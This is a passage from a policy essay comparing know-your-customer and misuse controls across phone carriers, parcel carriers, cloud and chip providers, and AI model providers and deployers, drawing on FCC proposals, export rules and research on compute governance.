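The FCC blames much of the remaining robocall problem on originating providers that barely check their customers. The existing rule doesn't specify what a company has to check. In April 2026 the commission adopted *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (FCC 26-27), which asks for comments on a detailed list of checks and uses the rules for banks as a model. A 1970 law made banks keep records that could help detect money laundering, and after September 11, 2001, Congress also required them to verify their customers' identities.

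| Customer | Information | Proof | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new or renewing phone customer (under discussion) | Name, physical address, government ID number, second phone number | Records such as a copy of a government ID | Four years after the customer leaves |
| High-volume phone customer (under discussion) | The same, plus intended use and the IP addresses that calls come from | Company formation records, proof of good standing, evidence of an address and a real business | Four years after the customer leaves |
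| Bank customer (existing law) | Name, date of birth, address, ID number | Documents, or a comparison with sources such as credit agencies | Five years after the account closes |

The FCC has not defined "high-volume", but suggests it could mean more calls than an individual or small business would typically make. It also lists warning signs that should lead to closer checks, including a virtual office, a newly created website and payment in cryptocurrency, though an honest startup could have all three.

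The FCC expects identity checks to deter some scammers and make others easier to find afterwards. However, these checks do not reveal what a customer plans to do, and criminals can use stolen documents. The question about intended use addresses the purpose of the calls more directly, but a scammer can lie.

Most of the document consists of questions, and the only drafted rule in it is a fine with a base amount of $2,500 for each call that results from a failure to know a customer. At that rate, a careless company would owe $2.5 million for a customer who made a thousand illegal calls. The FCC argues that a single fine per customer would ignore how much harm the customer did. It also asks whether companies that follow specified checks should be safe from penalties. Without that protection, a company would have good reason to refuse any customer who looked slightly odd, as Volokh would predict.

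The May proposal, FCC 26-32, takes a similar approach to dealings between phone companies. A company would have to confirm that any company sending it calls has a complete plan in the database, is entitled to sign calls if it claims to do so, and isn't on certain national security or enforcement lists. The National Law Review points out that the duty would cover all illegal calls, while the current rule covers only high volumes of them. The FCC also wants stricter conditions for giving a call an A or a B.

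Privacy groups oppose the customer checks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues in *The FCC's Spam Call Proposal Is Just a Data Collection Scheme* (Liu and Quintin, 2026) that the plan would collect vast amounts of personal information and still fail to stop spam calls. The EFF adds that an ID requirement would end anonymous phone lines, which survivors of domestic violence and people without a fixed address may depend on. *A new FCC proposal could spell the end of the burner phone* (Gioino, 2026) describes the same consequence for prepaid phones.

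The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) support the fight against robocalls but think the FCC is checking the wrong people. In a joint letter with other groups, CDT and EPIC (2026) point out that the FCC has consistently brought enforcement cases against internet phone companies, gateway providers and bulk operators, not people who buy prepaid phones in shops. This seems to me the best objection to the proposal. It makes the case for checking low-volume customers look weak but barely affects the case for checking high-volume ones.

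Comments on the April proposal closed in July 2026, and the FCC has since moved faster on related measures. A later FCC document on the database still described the checks between companies as proposals. In September the FCC proposed a public scorecard that would rate companies on how well they protect people from illegal robocalls, according to Keith's *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance* (2026). In November it adopted stricter conditions for internet phone companies that want direct access to phone numbers, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. It also barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US numbers, according to Mack's *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (2026).

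### Drugs and cigarettes by parcel

Parcel carriers have faced the same question without such detailed rules. In July 2014 a federal grand jury in San Francisco indicted FedEx for conspiring with illegal online pharmacies to distribute prescription drugs. Prosecutors said FedEx had kept delivering for the pharmacies despite repeated warnings from officials. They put the gains at $820 million or more, which exposed the company to a fine of about $1.6 billion. UPS had settled a similar investigation the year before by giving up $40 million and promising to watch for such customers.

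FedEx went to trial in June 2016, and prosecutors dropped all the charges within days. The case depended on criminal intent. Federal drug law allows common carriers to handle controlled drugs in the ordinary course of business, and FedEx said it had asked officials to name the illegal pharmacies so that it could stop serving them. The judge, Charles Breyer, called the company factually innocent. Because prosecutors dropped the case, no court ruled on how much a carrier has to know before it is criminally liable.

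New York, by contrast, won its case against UPS, because the company had agreed with the state in 2005 to stop delivering cigarettes to consumers and to audit shippers it had reason to suspect. Congress restricted the mailing and delivery of cigarettes in 2010, but exempted UPS from some of the new duties as long as it honoured that agreement. The state and New York City sued in 2015, saying that UPS had kept serving sellers of untaxed cigarettes. In 2017 a federal judge found that UPS had ignored clear warning signs and ordered it to pay about $247 million. An appeals court upheld the finding of liability in 2019 but cut the total to about $97.6 million.

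UPS had accepted a specific duty, for one product, with known triggers for an audit. Prosecutors tried to use criminal law to hold FedEx to a much vaguer standard. The pharmacies' drugs may well have done more harm than the cigarettes, but the amount of harm did not decide either case.

### Conditions for screening without ending carriage

Phone companies can block calls and still serve the public at large because the FCC restricts how they do it. Companies must treat callers and competitors even-handedly when they filter calls, so they cannot use spam as an excuse to block a rival's customers. They may not charge a separate fee for blocking or block emergency calls to 911, and they must make all reasonable efforts to let calls from government emergency numbers through.

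The blocking rules also don't require anyone to listen to conversations. A company can comply using phone numbers, signatures, call patterns and notices from the FCC, which keeps monitoring fairly limited. The comparison with AI is weakest here, because a model provider has to read requests to judge them.

Liability has to allow for honest mistakes in both directions. The safe harbours protect a company that blocks a lawful call after taking reasonable care, and a company that misses an illegal call isn't automatically at fault. A fine of $2,500 per call would upset that balance unless the FCC also protected companies that had made the required checks. The complaint rules would also need to change, because they help callers whose calls are blocked but not applicants whom a company refuses to take on as customers.

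## What can chip makers and cloud companies see and stop?

Cloud providers' billing and equipment records are enough to reveal that somebody is training a very large AI model, even if the provider never looks at the customer's content. Those records are almost no help in noticing a criminal who asks a coding assistant for attack code.

### What a cloud provider knows

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what information cloud companies collect, based on the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviews with six of them.

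| Information | Examples | Does the provider normally have it? | Can a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, IP address | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Measurements of the whole cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, but the work would probably run slower |
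| Measurements inside each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | Partly, but the work would probably run slower |
| Content of the work | Code, training data, prompts | No | |

A provider therefore knows how large a job is much better than it knows who is running it. It measures the chip-hours on its own equipment, but it gets the name on the account from the customer, who may be lying.

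The last row applies to customers who rent machines and run their own software on them. Cloud companies generally design their systems so they can't inspect that software. When a cloud company instead sells access to a ready-made AI model, it acts as a model provider and handles the prompts itself.

### The four roles

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for cloud providers in AI regulation: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. The proposal covers only the few customers who use enough computing power to build or run the most advanced models.

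As securer, the provider protects models from theft with guards, locks, firewalls and access controls. A thief who copied a closed model could misuse it without facing the developer's refusals or account checks. Heim and colleagues think a careful provider and customer can together stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not government-backed hackers.

Record keeping is the easiest job, since providers already store most of the relevant data for billing and fraud detection. Investigators could use the records after an incident to find out who had trained or run a model. Providers would keep the details confidential unless legally required to disclose them.

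A provider acting as a verifier checks what its customers claim. For example, a developer might say it is training several small models when it is really training a single large one that the law requires it to report. The provider could compare that claim with what its machines are doing. It might spot-check less risky work and monitor riskier work continuously.

As enforcer, the provider can refuse a customer, slow the work down, suspend it during an investigation, or close the account. Closing accounts is technically simple and common, but Heim and colleagues consider it currently impossible for a provider to stop one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Without that access, a provider that hears about one harmful model among a customer's twenty can ask the customer to remove it, but can stop it directly only by cutting off all twenty.

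The paper proposes keeping verification and enforcement separate. A provider might close an account because of information from the police, or it might find a violation itself and leave the response to a regulator. A company would then not have to act as both investigator and judge, which was the court's concern in Sokol's case.

### How well can a provider recognise AI training?

The simplest way to estimate the most computation a customer could have used requires only an invoice. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second, so the customer cannot have used more than about 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Training rarely runs chips at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the total would be about 3 × 10²⁵, or three times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic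 risk.

Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. It gives an upper limit on the size of any single job, but the customer may have run many small jobs or left some machines idle. To find out, the provider has to classify the work. They expected a leading training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips, keep them at a fairly constant load, produce regular patterns of traffic between machines, and exchange little data with the internet.

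Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns. In one widely quoted result, classifiers reached 95% accuracy on data that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected on more than 3,000 jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes this as accuracy in identifying AI training. But Heim and colleagues report that the classifiers were distinguishing AI jobs across ten model designs, which is a different task from picking out training from everything else a data centre does. Studies of other kinds of heavy computing reached similar accuracy, some from power use alone.

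These results probably overstate how well the method works. Researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested classifiers against customers who deliberately disguise their work. Even a 5% error rate could be too high. If 20 of a provider's 1,000 largest jobs are training runs that the law covers, software that is wrong 5% of the time would correctly flag 19 of them but also wrongly flag 49 other jobs, so most of the flagged jobs would be false alarms. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, using software to check the declarations, and following up when the results are inconclusive.

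Large-scale inference, the work a model does to answer requests, is also detectable. Heim and colleagues rate it as feasible to detect as large-scale training, but say training is especially practical to monitor because it needs so much computing power at once. A company that serves a model to users can spread the work over many smaller groups of machines. The load rises and falls with demand, and the constant exchange of data with the internet looks more like the traffic of an ordinary online service.

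The bigger difficulty is that a company that recognises inference still learns very little about misuse. The amount of computing power used shows roughly how many copies of a model are running and how fast, but not what anyone asked. A criminal who rents a single chip to run an open-weight model would look the same as thousands of students and small businesses doing so.

### Controls built into the chips

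Once a chip maker has sold its chips, it knows even less than a cloud provider. Several proposals would change this by building controls into the hardware. Ansari rated 20 measures for chips, data centres and supply chains on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative".

| Measure | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Stop sales to certain countries or companies | Currently deployable |
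| Location checks | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term, using software |
| On-chip metering | Count the operations a chip performs | Requires research and development |
| Off-switches | Disable a chip unless someone renews its digital licence | Requires research and development |
| Limits on links between chips | Make it hard to combine chips into a large cluster | Speculative |
| Shared control of training | Prevent a large training run until several parties approve it | Speculative |

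Location checks are the most advanced of the new ideas. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

Metering is much further off, even though the H100 already contains counters that track its operations. Engineers designed these counters to find faults, and someone who controls the machine may be able to tamper with them. Leading chip companies could need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, which could then take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. Off-switches also raise a political problem, because many governments would not accept chips that another country could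 turn off.

These measures could help enforce an export ban or a treaty on large training runs, but they would not help tell the security firm from the criminal, because a meter would count the same operations for both and an off-switch would stop both.

### Should cloud companies have to identify AI customers?

Cloud companies can check customers' identities without new hardware. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require these checks for customers who buy very large amounts of AI computing power. At the time, American cloud companies, unlike banks, had no duty to verify their customers' identities.

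Under the proposal, the government would set a threshold in total operations and revise it as training methods improved. Providers could work out each customer's total from the chip-hours they bill. They would identify customers above the threshold, look for signs of fraud, keep records and report those who matched a high-risk profile. The Commerce Department would need specialist staff to run the scheme, and other countries would need similar rules to keep customers from moving to providers there.

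Egan and Heim point out that a cloud provider can limit or end a customer's use at any time, whereas a seller can't take back a chip it has exported. They see this as a clear advantage of cloud controls over controls on chip sales, and it is partly why they opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. They thought a ban would take business away from American companies and encourage China to rely on its own technology.

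The scheme covers model development but not inference. It might reveal an unknown company building a model that could help design weapons, but it would not reveal someone misusing an existing model unless that person also needed an enormous amount of computing power.

Microsoft has supported the general idea since 2023, when its president, Brad Smith, proposed adapting the banks' rule so that companies responsible for powerful AI would know the cloud their models run on and the customers who use them, and would label AI-generated content. The case for making this a legal duty is that voluntary checks put careful companies at a disadvantage. Egan and Heim similarly argue that the government couldn't enforce the safety promises seven leading AI companies made in 2023, and that those promises were unlikely to change how other companies behaved. But a large company can afford a compliance department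 more easily than a small rival can, so Microsoft's support doesn't show that the cost would be low for everyone.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including small ones, and report any who trained highly capable AI models. It would not have covered domestic customers. The reporting duty came from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final. Ansari takes the order as evidence that reporting by cloud providers is workable, which seems generous because the rule that would have tested this had not taken effect.

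The strength of the privacy objection depends on whom the checks cover. Heim and colleagues respond that their proposal concerns a few large corporations, and that data protection law mainly protects individuals. That answer works well for a company renting 10,000 chips but badly for a rule that covers every foreign customer, because a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking everyone for some information. Under such a rule, a journalist who rents a small server under a false name to avoid a hostile government would face the same difficulty as the prepaid phone users whom the Electronic Frontier Foundation wants to protect.

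Monitoring has risks even when the customers are companies. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that detailed measurements of a machine could expose something about the customer's data, and that governments could overreach. They also expect American providers to become less competitive, because foreign customers, especially public bodies, may not want an American company to report on them to Washington. They think the market effect would be limited if the rules covered only work costing tens of millions of dollars or more. Identity checks can also be expensive when a customer is trying to hide. Banks sometimes commission intelligence reports to discover who really owns a company. A cloud provider could do this for a handful of huge customers but not for millions of small ones.

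### Renting chips that a customer cannot buy

Lawmakers have gone further on Chinese access to American chips than on identity checks for AI customers in general. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that export rules did not cover computing power provided through the cloud, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could therefore legally rent the same chip in another country. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* calculates that such rentals could raise China's access to advanced AI computing power by about 60% in 2026, if reports that China can use the equivalent of 670,000 H100s are right.

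The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau clear power over this kind of rental. The House of Representatives passed its version in January 2026, but the Senate's version was still in committee that summer. Any version will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

The two versions would cover different layers of AI. The Senate text covers only the rental of basic computing infrastructure. IAPS considers this too narrow and recommends including managed platforms, where the cloud company looks after the machines, because a customer could train the same model there. The House text appears to cover finished software too, so it could let the government restrict foreign access to AI models as well as chips. If Congress does cover software, IAPS wants it to set careful limits.

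The Bureau of Industry and Security has meanwhile used its existing power over chips. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for some exports to China and Macau that the bureau had previously presumed it would refuse, including chips such as Nvidia's H200. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists customer checks and safeguards on remote access among the conditions.

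A much wider rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It mainly requires exporters of advanced AI chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a significant amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It also makes companies investigate who their customers are and who owns them. The stated aim, in the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to prevent customers from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip shipments.

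A data centre that starts serving such a customer after its chips have arrived can also need a licence. Those that were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions.

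The bureau sets the threshold for a significant amount at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. At 40% of full speed, that many chips would need more than a year to reach the EU's 10²⁵ operations, so the licence requirement begins well below the scale of a leading training run. Operators must add up the computing power across data centres that work together as one system, so a customer can't avoid the threshold by splitting the chips between two connected buildings.

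To enforce most of this, the bureau needs to know who owns a customer and how many chips it uses, which data centres know or can reasonably find out. The exception for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses products for online shoppers, is harder to apply. Chinese companies don't trigger the licence requirement when they use the chips for these systems, but the same chips can also run other AI models, and a data centre that doesn't inspect its customers' code has to rely largely on what they say they are running.

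The rule applies only when someone exports chips or transfers them abroad, so it does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act could cover those rentals. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier overseas rentals could be challenged. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

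### Nudify websites

Some misuse is visible without access to prompts or code. "Nudify" websites use AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude image, and many advertise this on their home pages. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 of these sites and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62, and that 54 had used Google's sign-in system. Together the sites averaged 18.5 million visitors a month and may have been making up to $36 million a year.

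Amazon and Google both had terms they could enforce against such customers. When Wired magazine reported the findings, Amazon said it acted quickly on reports of violations, and Google said some of the sites broke its rules and that it was taking action. The counts suggest that neither company had been looking very hard for these sites, though anyone could visit them.

The effect of a cut-off depends on what the company supplies. If a host closes the account, the site goes offline until it finds another host. A content delivery company keeps copies of a site's pages close to visitors and can shield the site's main server from attack, so a site that loses this service may become slower and more vulnerable but stay online. Without Google's sign-in, users have to create a password. The figures show how many sites used these suppliers, not how many would have disappeared without them. The AI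 model that makes the images may also run on another company's machines.

A nudify site is still much easier for a host to judge than a coding assistant. Its purpose is usually clear from its advertising, and if in doubt, the host's employees can test the service with a suitable picture, without looking at customer files. Cutting it off also blocks very little lawful use.

Shops can use a general photo editor to show a jacket in several colours, but a teenager can use the same tool to make a classmate appear naked. If one edit in a thousand is abusive, a host that closes the service blocks 999 lawful edits for each abusive one. The host can't detect the abuse from the home page, which describes only the lawful uses, or from the chip-hours or power bill. A nudify site could also call itself a photo editor, and the host would then have to rely on complaints and tests to identify it. If the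 service really is general, the host can pass complaints on and require the operator to deal with them, but only someone who can see the individual requests can tell which edits are abusive.

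## What can model providers and deployers see and stop?

A model provider can read the individual requests that a host never sees. If the photo editor sends its pictures to a model through an API, the provider receives the shop's photo of a jacket, the teenager's photo of a classmate and the instructions for both edits. The provider may not know who sent the pictures or whether the classmate agreed. It can still filter requests and answers, review accounts, verify or suspend customers, and train the model to refuse harmful requests.

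### The usage policy

Providers use these controls to enforce their usage policies. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 prohibitions. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, OpenAI's 46, and the startup Writer's 14. The developers alone decided what to prohibit, and they rarely explained how they enforced their rules.

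Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its models, including developers who use the API, customers who reach its Claude models through a cloud company or reseller, and the end users of other companies' products. If the coding assistant in the running example used Claude, the criminal would be breaking Anthropic's rules despite never having dealt with the company. The current version of the policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas.

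Anthropic's policy prohibits exploiting flaws in a system without the owner's authorization but allows lawful, authorized security testing. This rule distinguishes a security firm from a criminal by the owner's consent, so to apply it, Anthropic first has to find out what the owner agreed to.

### Refusals, filters and account reviews

Developers can train a model to refuse requests before anyone uses it. For example, Klyman reports that OpenAI removed some erotic material from GPT-4's training data and then trained the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice. A model keeps this training wherever it runs, and the provider doesn't need any records about the customer. But the model can judge a request only from the conversation. If a user writes "I have permission to test this server", the model can't check with the server's owner.

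The next control is a classifier, separate software that checks requests, answers or both for signs of misuse and can block them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that four large suppliers each offer this filtering differently. Amazon sells filters that customers configure themselves. Anthropic runs its own filters on its servers. OpenAI offers a free moderation tool that the deployer has to call separately. Google lets customers choose how strictly to filter four kinds of harmful content, but they can't turn off its filter for child sexual abuse material. A rule that simply required "output filtering" would therefore mean something different at each company.

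A filter usually has to judge a single exchange within moments, while reviewers of a whole account have more evidence and more time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of safety measures built into models, explain in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) why account review is easier. An account may contain hundreds of requests, and sometimes an attack has already taken place, which helps show what the user intended. For example, a request for a short article about vaccines looks innocent until the article appears on fifty fake social media accounts.

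Account review finds misuse only after the model has answered, so it mainly helps stop the next attempt. It may also deter people who fear prosecution or losing their accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2024 that they had no reliable evidence of how well it worked, because developers published little about it.

When Anthropic suspects a violation, it can warn the customer, slow or limit the service, suspend the account or close it. The milder steps matter most when the customer is a deployer with many honest users. Anthropic's policy also prohibits helping a banned person get back in through another account. A deployer can't screen for banned people unless Anthropic tells it who they are.

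### Vetted access for security and biology work

Some providers now verify certain customers and then relax the filters for them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organizations and individuals |
| Red Team Access | Authorized attempts to break into systems, writing attack code | Organizations, with up to 75 users |
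| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations, with up to 25 users |

An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm must provide one professional credential, such as a recognized accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without one can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, advertises testing services, employs at least two certified testers and has done recent work for a client.

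These are much better indicators of a customer's purpose than a name and a payment card. A criminal can steal an identity document fairly easily, but would find it harder to build a year of public business history and hire two certified employees. But the checks take time. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but says high demand is currently slowing its decisions.

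Approval covers only work on the organization's own systems. A firm that tests clients' systems needs a second approval, and its own staff must operate the model and review whatever the client receives. Companies can also apply to offer certain defensive products whose users can't direct the model, but not yet products that let customers write their own prompts. The software company in the running example therefore couldn't use one approval to relax the filters for all its subscribers.

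Professional credentials are not always enough. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it also considers the laws where an organization operates, the risk that someone diverts the model's capabilities or forces the organization to share them, and who the work is ultimately for. It is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access.

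Anthropic runs a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for biology, and approval for security work leaves the biology filters unchanged. This makes sense because a skilled network tester has no obvious need for help with biological viruses. OpenAI has a comparable scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber, according to *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, a blog post by Liu, who uses both.

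### Missing records and other companies' clouds

Account review depends on keeping records, and some customers don't want the provider to keep any. According to the suppliers' documents, which Ansari collected in May 2026, OpenAI normally kept its abuse-detection logs for 30 days, and Google kept its standard ones for 90. OpenAI could approve a customer for zero data retention, under which it stored no content.

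If a provider doesn't store content, a filter can still block a request as it arrives, but nobody can review the request later. Suppose police find an unusual piece of attack code on a victim's server and ask the provider which customer requested it. If the customer had zero data retention, or the crime happened four months ago, the provider may have no text to search.

Anthropic therefore normally requires members of its cyber programme to let it retain data. It makes an exception for organizations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models, but only for internal use. It also plans to let eligible organizations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. This would preserve the evidence, and it may reassure a bank that doesn't want details of its security flaws stored on someone else's computers.

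A model provider may also lose information when its model runs on another company's cloud. Anthropic's cyber programme normally requires people to review the warnings that its software raises, but Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support this, so only organizations with a data exemption can use the programme there. On one of Google's platforms, customers have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use. Whether people review warnings about the same model's use may therefore depend on which cloud it runs on.

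The cloud company may add its own controls. Ansari notes that Google checks images sent to Anthropic's models for suspected child sexual abuse, in addition to Anthropic's own filters, and logs prompts and answers for some advanced models for 60 days. These controls give investigators a second source of evidence, but they also mean that customers can't learn all the rules from the model provider's policy alone.

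Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) say in *Position* that cloud companies could do more when they serve a ready-made model. Software could look for strong signs of a particular misuse, such as work on a dangerous pathogen, and save only the matching logs. It could also look for unusual jumps in computing use, since a search for software flaws may involve running a model for a very long time. Either signal could be a false alarm, but Goemans and colleagues think both together might justify a closer look, unless the activity fits what a verified customer is supposed to be doing. However, they doubt that content monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal and commercially viable.

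### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari rated 20 ways to govern AI while it answers requests, on the same scale as the earlier work on chips. Monitoring mechanisms produce records of what a model does, verification mechanisms help outsiders trust those records, and enforcement mechanisms restrict what the model or its users can do.

| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
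| Currently deployable (15) | Counting tokens; counting reasoning and stored tokens separately; recording the region that served a request; identifying accounts and tracing requests | Signing an AI agent's actions; reporting capability tests; logging the sources of an answer; showing the model's reasoning | Access control; output filters; geographic limits; rate limits; permissions for agents; isolated environments for tools; suspension |
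| Near-term (2) | Classifying requests by the parts of the model they activate | Proving that a model ran in a secure area of a chip | |
| Requires research and development (2) | | Mathematical proof that a particular model gave an answer; a hardware-backed certificate for each answer | |
| Speculative (1) | Measuring the energy each request uses | | |

All seven enforcement mechanisms are in the top row, "currently deployable," which means that at least one major supplier already sells the underlying technology. A mechanism can meet that definition without stopping misuse. Ansari finds that most of the mechanisms work best against less capable users and depend on a cooperative deployer.

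The standard for rating a mechanism deployable can be low. Ansari gives that rating to reports of capability tests, although their accuracy depends on the honesty of the company that writes them. OpenAI planned to close one of the products on which this rating is based by the end of November 2026. The ratings also involve some judgement. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed exactly with Ansari on five, and rated the other two slightly more cautiously.

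The gaps in verification mainly affect regulators. A provider can already count tokens and filter answers, but outsiders have few ways to confirm that it is doing so or that it is running the model it claims to run. Several of the mechanisms available now also measure only how much a customer uses a model, so they are no better than a meter on a chip at distinguishing a security firm from a criminal.

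### What the deployer knows

A deployer often knows who is asking and why. If an intensive care nurse asks about the lethal dose of a sedative through a hospital's own system, the hospital can tell that the question comes from a nurse on duty there. A model provider that sees only the question might reasonably worry about suicide or murder.

A deployer can also refuse far more than a model provider can without blocking legitimate uses. A bank can limit its chatbot to questions about accounts and payments. Its customers don't need the chatbot to write attack code, so it can refuse all such requests. A model provider that did the same would block every honest security tester. Similarly, a travel company can let its AI agent search for flights but require the customer to approve each payment.

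Anthropic's policy leaves other tasks to deployers because Anthropic can't do them itself. When AI produces personal medical or legal advice, or helps decide on a loan or job application, a qualified person must generally review the result first and have the authority to change it. The affected person must also know that AI was involved. Consumer chatbots must disclose that they are not human. Anthropic can write these rules into a contract, but it can't see whether a doctor read the advice before approving it.

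Many deployers are too small to do much checking. A startup with 500 subscribers who each pay $20 a month has $10,000 in monthly revenue, and one full-time employee to review suspicious accounts could easily cost half of that. Ansari counts thousands of companies that build on the large suppliers' models, and their responsibilities are not always obvious to them. For example, some AI agents can operate a computer much as a person would. OpenAI provides an isolated environment in which an agent can run code safely, while Anthropic mostly expects its customers to set one up.

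Other deployers could stop misuse but have no motive to, because the harm usually falls on strangers and every account they close loses them a paying customer. Nudify sites are the extreme case. Their whole business is misuse, so a regulator can't expect them to screen out the people they advertise to.

Most deployers may not need elaborate safety programmes. Goemans and colleagues point out that most products built on advanced models, such as language-learning apps, don't make the models meaningfully more capable. They doubt that it would be feasible or useful to demand more from these companies than existing law does. But when a product is much more capable than its underlying model, as a specialised coding assistant might be, the deployer understands the added risk best and should take at least some responsibility for it. Regulators would first have to find these few products among a very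 large number of ordinary ones.

### The end-to-end argument

Engineers designing computer networks faced a similar choice about which jobs the network should do and which it should leave to the programs at either end. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) concludes that the network can't completely do a job that needs knowledge only those programs have, although a partial version in the network may improve performance.

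Their main example is sending a file from one computer to another. The network can check that the data doesn't change on the way, but a disk or a computer's memory may also corrupt the file. The receiving program therefore has to check the complete file and ask for it again if something is wrong. Once it does that, even perfect checks inside the network add little.

Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology assumed that their network was reliable because it checked data as it travelled between the machines that linked its parts. But one of those machines was swapping two bytes about once in every million while copying data internally. This gradually corrupted the source files of an operating system, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old printouts.

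Partial checks in the network can still be useful. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file that takes 100 messages arrives complete only about 37% of the time, and longer files arrive complete much less often. Repairing some losses along the way avoids much of the resending. But functions built into the network add overhead for everyone who uses it, including those who don't need them, and the network may perform them less efficiently than the endpoints would because it has less information.

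Applied to AI, the argument favours placing controls with deployers. A model provider can't fully judge a request's purpose, since the relevant facts are at the user's end. Like the network's partial checks, its filters reduce the number of problems but don't replace the final check. They also affect every customer, including honest security testers.

But the comparison has a serious weakness, because both parties to a file transfer want the file to arrive intact, whereas a criminal using an AI service wants the safety check to fail. Saltzer and colleagues briefly considered this kind of problem. They thought programs should encrypt their own messages, but accepted that a network might also encrypt everything to stop a misbehaving user from leaking information. The two kinds of encryption served different requirements, and neither could fully meet both.

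Two later papers, Moors's *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"* and Clark and Blumenthal's *The End-to-End Argument and Application Design* (2011), give trust a larger role, treating it as an important criterion for deciding where a function belongs. Clark and Blumenthal also observe that the 1984 paper divides the world into the network and everything else, so it doesn't directly address servers that sit between two users. A model provider fits this division even less well, because it writes the attack code rather than just passing along the criminal's request.

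### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion about AI with a different argument. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it. Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a deadline is near and the details are attached. The danger is in the attachment, which the model never sees, so the model would have to refuse to write any emails to prevent all phishing emails.

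They make the same point about disinformation. Even a model that never wrote anything false could summarise true news stories for someone who then presents them misleadingly. They cite research that found true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. They therefore want most defences to be where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, which work whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

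Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for sexual images of children. They originally made another for nonconsensual sexual images of adults, but corrected themselves after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person shown consented. They still think a provider can sensibly refuse to make nude images at all, because users would lose much less of value than if it refused to write emails.

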